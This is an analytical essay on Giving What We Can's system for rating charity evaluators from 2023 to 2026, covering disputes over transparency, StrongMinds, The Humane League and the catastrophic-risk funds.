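Kaufman found another gap the same week. In *GWWC's handling of conflicting funding bars* (2023), he asked why GWWC labelled IGN, a charity that promotes iodised salt, top-rated but not GiveDirectly or the deworming charity SCI, when Founders Pledge recommended all three. GWWC told him that it had its own threshold of about three times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, and that Founders Pledge shared internal estimates with it. Kaufman thought this system was good and wanted GWWC to publish it, though it didn't fully explain the decision on SCI. Hoeijmakers agreed that the criteria could include more detail, but said that the threshold would take a lot of explaining and that Founders Pledge might not want its rough ratings made public.

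Founders Pledge's estimate of six times cash put StrongMinds well above GWWC's threshold. But that estimate used the Happier Lives Institute's effect sizes, and the institute later cut its own estimate for StrongMinds from 8 times cash to 3.7. If Founders Pledge's figure fell in the same proportion, it would be about 2.8 (6 × 3.7/8), just under the threshold. The calculation is rough, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top* continues to rate StrongMinds a top charity. But the calculation suggests that the label could have depended on numbers that donors couldn't find on GWWC's website.

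GWWC kept to its policy for most of 2023. It gave the top-rated label to three deworming charities, including SCI (by then called Unlimit Health), based on new Founders Pledge research that wasn't public at the time.

### Can checking an evaluator replace a public case?

Hoeijmakers accepted that GWWC's policy had a drawback. When evaluators publish their work, outsiders can find mistakes in it, and evaluators have more reason to avoid them. Much of this benefit is lost if few evaluations are public and donors don't read them. He called this a real accountability and transparency problem, and one of the main reasons for GWWC's planned research. GWWC had announced that research a month before Simon_M's post, so the dispute didn't cause it. But the plan gave Hoeijmakers an alternative to Kaufman's rule, because GWWC's researchers could examine evaluators' private work.

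Evaluating evaluators can uncover problems that outsiders would miss. Besides the errors in the Founders Pledge global health fund's estimates, Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) raised a concern about too little peer review at the fund, whose manager had just left. These problems would have been hard to find in write-ups as short as the one on Suvita.

But GWWC learns little about any one charity by checking the evaluator that recommends it. Suppose an evaluator recommends 20 charities, of which 18 deserve it, and GWWC examines three at random. There is a 72% chance that it examines neither of the two bad ones. GWWC may be right to trust the evaluator overall, but that doesn't help donors to those two charities. GWWC can't easily examine many more, since in 2024 it spent an average of about 10 researcher-days on each evaluation, including planning and correspondence.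 If the evaluator publishes its work on each charity, somebody who knows about depression questionnaires can look for problems in one evaluation without examining the other 19.

Publishing an evaluation doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The StrongMinds report had been public for almost four years when Simon_M criticised it, and Hoeijmakers called his post an exception to the rule that donors don't read such reports. But one careful reader can inform all the others, so Kaufman's rule would be useful even if readers like Simon_M are rare. GWWC's checks seem a good substitute for public reports on a fund's many small grants, which would cost too much to write up individually, but a weaker one when GWWC recommends a charity by name.

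### What happened to the label

GWWC published its first recommendations under the new system on 27 November 2023. *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (Hoeijmakers, Townsend and Alana HF, 2023) listed five funds and five charities, down from 12 and 14 a year earlier. StrongMinds was no longer among them, 11 months after Simon_M's post. GWWC now recommended only funds and charities backed by evaluators it had examined and decided to rely on, and it explained on StrongMinds's page that it hadn't yet looked into Founders Pledge. It dropped StrongMinds for that reason, not because it had come to agree with Simon_M about the evidence.

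Giving What We Can (GWWC) still thought StrongMinds might be a good choice. GWWC's *Why do you highlight charities or funds that you haven't recommended?* suggested it as one alternative for donors who wanted to investigate further. But GWWC has since relied on neither the Founders Pledge fund nor the Happier Lives Institute, so StrongMinds hasn't regained its recommended status. According to GWWC's *StrongMinds*, donors can still give to the charity through the platform, but GWWC doesn't recommend it.

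The new system had much the same drawback that Hoeijmakers had predicted for Kaufman's rule. The 2023 list had no recommendations in mental health, climate change or "meta" work.

In practice, the results also came close to what Kaufman had wanted. The Humane League was the only charity on the 2023 list that wasn't one of GiveWell's. Hoeijmakers and colleagues acknowledged that the case for it drew on two reports more than four years old and a direct referral from Open Philanthropy, and published a list of the recommendation's limitations. After GWWC dropped it in 2024, only GiveWell's top charities were left, all of which have detailed public evaluations.

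GWWC doesn't require evaluations to be public. Giving What We Can's *2025 Inclusion Criteria* (2025) requires a charity to be recommended by an evaluator GWWC has vetted, but only "generally" requires supporting public evidence or reasoning. GWWC could therefore still recommend a charity based on a vetted evaluator's private evaluation.

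## How well did the evaluations serve transparency and donors with different values?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) published its first evaluations in November 2023. It aimed for "usefulness, transparency, and justifiability" rather than comprehensiveness or a uniform procedure. Its researchers investigated whatever seemed most likely to change a recommendation, explained their judgement calls, and stopped once they could defend a decision.

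### The 2023 round

GWWC chose two evaluators in each of three cause areas so it could compare them. It favoured evaluators that its donors already supported or it had trusted before. In its survey of 16 effective giving organisations, it also asked which new evaluators they would consider following after a good review. The Happier Lives Institute was mentioned most often, followed by Longview with six mentions.

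The researchers sent each evaluator general questions and requests for documents. They used the responses to choose the "cruxes", the questions that would decide whether GWWC relied on the evaluator. For the Animal Welfare Fund, one crux was whether its way of grading applications tracked marginal cost-effectiveness. Evaluators could comment on the cruxes, and GWWC changed some in response. Each evaluation took about 10 researcher-days, as in 2024.

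GWWC first described its standard as whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities according to some plausible worldview. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could meet this standard if it were taken literally. GWWC explained that it had meant, roughly, that it had evaluated no clearly better option. This looser standard is easier to meet in a cause area with few alternatives.

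Giving What We Can began six evaluations and completed five:

| Cause area | Evaluator | Decision | Share of GWWC's new fund for the area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global health and wellbeing | GiveWell | Rely on it | All, on GiveWell's advice |
| Global health and wellbeing | Happier Lives Institute | Stopped early, because finishing seemed too costly for the benefit | None |
| Animal welfare | EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund | Recommend | Half |
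| Animal welfare | Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) | Don't rely on its charity list or recommend its Movement Grants | None |
| Global catastrophic risks | EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund | Recommend | Half |
| Global catastrophic risks | Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund | Recommend | Half |

The other half of the animal welfare fund went to The Humane League. Because the new list of recommendations was so short, GWWC also highlighted a few "additional opportunities" in each area, according to its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*.

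GWWC launched the three funds in the last column on 27 November 2023. A donor picks a cause area, and GWWC divides the money among the evaluators it relies on, changing the split when its research changes. Some readers asked why GWWC needed its own funds when EA Funds, then under the same parent organisation, already had similar ones. Hoeijmakers replied that EA Funds mostly considered projects that applied to it, whereas GWWC could draw on any evaluator that passed. At first this made little difference, because few evaluators had passed and two of the three new funds sent half their money to EA Funds.

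GWWC was open about having conflicts of interest in many of the evaluations, not always having full access to information, and having little expertise in the evaluators' subjects. Its evaluation of Longview is the clearest example. Townsend (2023) disclosed in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* that GWWC had initiated the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its grant reports. GWWC handed the report writing over to Longview partway through the evaluation. Longview showed GWWC its nearly complete reasoning for only some of the fund's grants, and GWWC couldn't publish the details of what it saw. Townsend acknowledged that readers would still have to trust GWWC's judgement to a significant extent.

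The evaluation also showed that GWWC itself had not been transparent enough. In almost every case that Townsend could check, Longview had considered the arguments against a grant, but the public reports left them out. He attributed this largely to GWWC, which had written the reports.

### Who decides which worldviews are plausible?

GWWC compares evaluators only within a cause area and leaves the choice between areas to donors. Whether it is better to protect a child from malaria or many hens from cages depends partly on how much hens matter, which GWWC can't learn by inspecting an evaluator. Donors can also support the same area for different reasons. One may want to reduce catastrophic risks for the sake of future generations, and another because a disaster in the next few decades could kill people alive today.

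But GWWC still has to decide which areas to offer. It chose three that it thought contained some of the most cost-effective opportunities across a broad range of plausible worldviews, drawing on research by organisations such as Open Philanthropy. Vasco Grilo challenged this choice when Hoeijmakers and colleagues took questions in November 2023. He asked whether GWWC was confident that the Animal Welfare Fund was less than ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's Top Charities Fund. He also asked whether GWWC had considered that people whose lives are saved go on to eat meat, which could mean that GiveWell's charities do more harm to animals than good to people. He had searched GWWC's evaluation of GiveWell for "animal" and "meat" and found neither word.

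Townsend answered that GWWC wasn't confident about the first point, which depends on how one values animals, and hadn't considered the second. He thought plenty of people reasonably put humans first or prefer programmes with strong evidence, and GWWC wanted to serve them. He conceded that this raised the question of who decides what counts as reasonable. He called it "a subjective judgement formed by the research team", informed by other organisations' work, and said GWWC didn't have a strong justification for it.

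Townsend also explained why he didn't just follow his own views. If he were donating that day, he would probably give everything to GWWC's fund for catastrophic risks, but he knew others would disagree. GWWC would likely suggest that a donor with $1 million and no preference split the money equally between its three funds, though Townsend didn't claim this was the best possible split.

Grilo then asked whether habit was influencing GWWC's judgement. About 65% of pledge donations between 2020 and 2022 went to improving human lives and 7% to animals, so GWWC might hesitate to tell most of its donors that they had chosen the wrong area. He compared this to a charity rater that realises overhead costs are a poor measure but keeps publishing them because its reputation depends on them. Townsend agreed that GWWC should watch for this influence.

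The donation figures show that GWWC had a motive, but not that it acted on it. Its suggested equal split would give animals 33%, nearly five times their share of members' donations. However, GWWC did give priority to examining evaluators its donors already used.

Grilo's question about meat is harder to dismiss, because donors who care about both people and animals need an answer to choose between the two areas, and GWWC leaves that choice to them. Donors who care only about people can ignore the question. Townsend said that GWWC would be interested in considering it in its next investigation. GWWC's summary of its 2025 evaluation of GiveWell doesn't mention animals.

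### The exception for The Humane League

After deciding not to rely on ACE's charity list, GWWC had only one recommendation left in animal welfare, the Animal Welfare Fund. It wanted an alternative, so it asked ACE for more evidence on three of ACE's 11 recommended charities. That evidence wasn't enough for any of them, but GWWC had other evidence on The Humane League. Founders Pledge had evaluated the charity's campaigns in 2018, the research organisation Rethink Priorities had reviewed chicken welfare campaigns in 2019, and Open Philanthropy told GWWC that the charity could use more money well. GWWC had not evaluated any of these three organisations as evaluators.

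A commenter, James, asked why GWWC didn't let the Animal Welfare Fund manage all of the money, since the fund's managers could support The Humane League themselves if they thought it was the best option. Hoeijmakers replied that GWWC had found the fund good enough to recommend, but not good enough to defer to on everything. He added that many of the fund's grants had little independent evidence behind them, so donors who didn't want to rely so much on the managers' judgement could reasonably prefer a campaign with published evidence.

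That is a good reason for a second recommendation, but it doesn't explain why GWWC should have chosen The Humane League. James worried that GWWC was favouring charities whose results were easy to measure. He pointed out that most of ACE's charities had no chance of being recommended, because GWWC had looked at only three. Hoeijmakers confirmed this and accepted some measurability bias, which he called "a bullet worth biting". GWWC had picked The Humane League largely because evidence about it was readily available, and the others might have been better or much worse. He also confirmed that GWWC had asked Open Philanthropy whether The Humane League was cost-effective, not which charity was best.

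Hoeijmakers' claim became weaker during the exchange. He first called The Humane League's campaigns GWWC's "best guess" for maximising expected impact, alongside the Animal Welfare Fund. Later he said GWWC wasn't claiming they were among the top two options, only that this was the best recommendation it could make with the information it had. The later claim is easier to defend, but donors probably took a "top-rated" label to mean the earlier one. ACE had a similar concern. It did not think The Humane League was better than its other recommended charities, and it would have liked more time and the chance to make a case for more than three charities.

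GWWC did well on transparency here. It said it expected the campaigns to be less cost-effective, perhaps much less, than in 2016–2017. James could object in such detail because GWWC had explained itself so fully.

In 2024, GWWC replaced The Humane League with ACE's Movement Grants. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers said that having two recommendations in animal welfare made it less useful to investigate The Humane League again. But both are funds whose managers choose the grants, so the donor Hoeijmakers had described in 2023, who would rather rely on published evidence than on a grantmaker's judgement, no longer had a recommended option in animal welfare.

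### Two funds for catastrophic risks

The Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund both supported work on risks from AI, pandemics and other threats. The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants, often to individuals, and a larger share of its grants than of Longview's concerned AI. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists, for example, a $6,000 grant for a month-long review of research on in-context learning (how AI models learn from examples in their prompts) and its relevance to safety. Longview's fund made fewer, larger grants, generally to bigger organisations, and aimed to choose projects that most donors could understand.

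Townsend thought Longview had the better grantmaking process. The Long-Term Future Fund had struggled to keep up with a surge in applications, and needed to respond faster and record its reasoning better. But its grants were more likely to go to projects that nobody else would have funded. Longview's fund often paid for work that another funder would have supported anyway. This can still do good if it frees the other funder's money for something equally valuable, but that requires the funders to coordinate. Townsend had seen plenty of indirect evidence that Longview did this, but he hadn't checked detailed examples.

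He described two of Longview's grants in some depth. For one, made several years earlier, he compared Longview's forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. For the other, a technical grant, he looked for mistakes and found no significant ones, but he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

GWWC found "no clear, justifiable reasons" to prefer either fund, so it recommended both and split its own fund evenly between them. Townsend wrote that he hadn't been able to make a useful comparison, so the even split doesn't mean GWWC found the funds equally cost-effective. Suppose one fund does two units of good per dollar and the other does one, and GWWC can't tell which is which. An even split does 1.5 units per dollar, the same as choosing a fund at random would do on average. Giving everything to the better fund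 would do two, so further research might have gained another 0.5 units per dollar.

The report was more useful to donors with firm views. Someone who thought AI was by far the most urgent risk could learn from it that the Long-Term Future Fund was a closer fit, and someone who wanted fuller explanations could choose Longview.

The recommendation itself could mislead donors who compared cause areas. GWWC had turned down the Founders Pledge global health fund for not clearly meeting its own cost-effectiveness bar, while Longview's fund had no numerical bar. Townsend accepted Longview's explanation that it made few enough grants to rank them against each other, which is reasonable. GWWC also consistently compared each fund with the alternatives in its own area, which in global health meant GiveWell. But a recommendation in one area could rest on much weaker evidence than a rejection in another.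 GWWC said on its website that its confidence varied between areas, but a donor who looked only at the list of recommendations could miss this.

### Did evaluators change in response?

The best evidence that they did is that ACE adjusted its Movement Grants after the 2023 evaluation. GWWC had thought that ACE was spreading the money across many groups at the expense of impact, and giving too much weight to countries with little animal advocacy. ACE agreed to keep considering fewer, larger grants, but defended its focus on neglected countries and its funding of some regional projects. A year later, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers found that ACE had improved how it selected and sized grants, how it weighed neglected countries, and the quality of the last grants it funded.

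So ACE appears to have moved towards GWWC's view even on a point where it had disagreed. It also had a financial reason to do so, because the new verdict brought Movement Grants half of GWWC's animal welfare fund. However, ACE had already been planning some improvements, and GWWC was judging changes it had suggested. The new verdict is good evidence that the evaluations influenced ACE, but weaker evidence that animals were better off.

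ACE's charity list failed GWWC's evaluation again in 2024. GWWC still thought that ACE paid too little attention to what the next donation would achieve. Animal Charity Evaluators (2024) accepted some suggestions, such as working more on cost-effectiveness models, but resisted others. It was reluctant to return to evaluating charities every year, because charities had found that too demanding. It also had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff for this work, compared with about 39 researchers at GiveWell. It doubted that GWWC would ever rate a list of whole charities as highly as a fund that can pay for selected projects.

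ACE also suspected that publishing detailed reviews had put it at a disadvantage, because GWWC's criticisms seemed to draw more on those reviews than on ACE's internal decisions. If so, GWWC was giving evaluators a reason to publish less, which would work against its own aim of transparency. GWWC could avoid this by giving more weight to internal documents, but then its conclusions would be harder for readers to check.

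### GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute in 2025

In 2025, Giving What We Can doubled the time it spent on each organisation to about 20 researcher-days. It re-evaluated GiveWell by checking its work on one top charity's vitamin A programme and on two other grants, and kept its recommendation. It also returned to the evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute that it had abandoned in 2023.

In 2023, Giving What We Can noticed how much GiveWell's conclusions depended on subjective judgements, especially about how to compare saving lives with improving them. The Happier Lives Institute matters for donors with different values because it looks for charities that suit those who care most about improving lives. Giving What We Can (2025) asked whether the institute's recommendations were at least as good as GiveWell's for those donors, which is a fairer test than asking whether the institute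 agreed with GiveWell.

GWWC updated the institute's 2022 estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation with assumptions from the institute's more recent work on another charity. The estimate rose to roughly the level of the institute's top recommendations. GWWC also questioned how the institute had used evidence on Friendship Bench, a talk therapy charity. Few clients attended many sessions, and the charity's own monitoring suggested much smaller effects than the combined results of published studies.

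The institute agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent and planned to fix them. But it thought it was too early to conclude that preventing malaria improves lives that much, because there was little direct evidence on how it affects wellbeing, while there was a lot for therapy. GWWC called its refusal "an unusually difficult decision" and said reasonable people could disagree with it.

GWWC's estimate was highly uncertain, so it gives donors who want to improve lives only a weak reason to prefer GiveWell's charities. GWWC had dealt with uncertainty about the two catastrophic-risk funds by recommending both. It treated the Happier Lives Institute differently because it wasn't confident that the institute's process reliably found charities as good as GiveWell's. The cases do differ, but GWWC's decision left these donors without a recommendation designed for them. They can at least read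 GWWC's reasons and decide whether they agree.

### The missing 2026 results

Giving What We Can last evaluated Longview's and EA Funds' catastrophic-risk funds in 2023. In 2025, it listed them among its next priorities for re-evaluation, along with the Animal Welfare Fund. Longview and EA Funds have since announced that both catastrophic-risk funds are closing. In June 2026, Giving What We Can was still dividing money between them based on the 2023 evaluations. It sent each fund $68,672 and £37,835 that month, plus a smaller amount in euros to Longview's.

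By early December 2026, GWWC had not published any results from a 2026 round. It is evaluating Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund this year and plans to evaluate a wider set of catastrophic-risk funds in early 2027. It will probably hold some of the donations it has received since October until those evaluations are finished. GWWC's *Best Charities* now lists six options in global health and two in animal welfare, but no outside fund or charity for catastrophic risks. Donors whose main concern is AI can give to GWWC's own fund and wait, or choose a programme that GWWC hasn't vetted.
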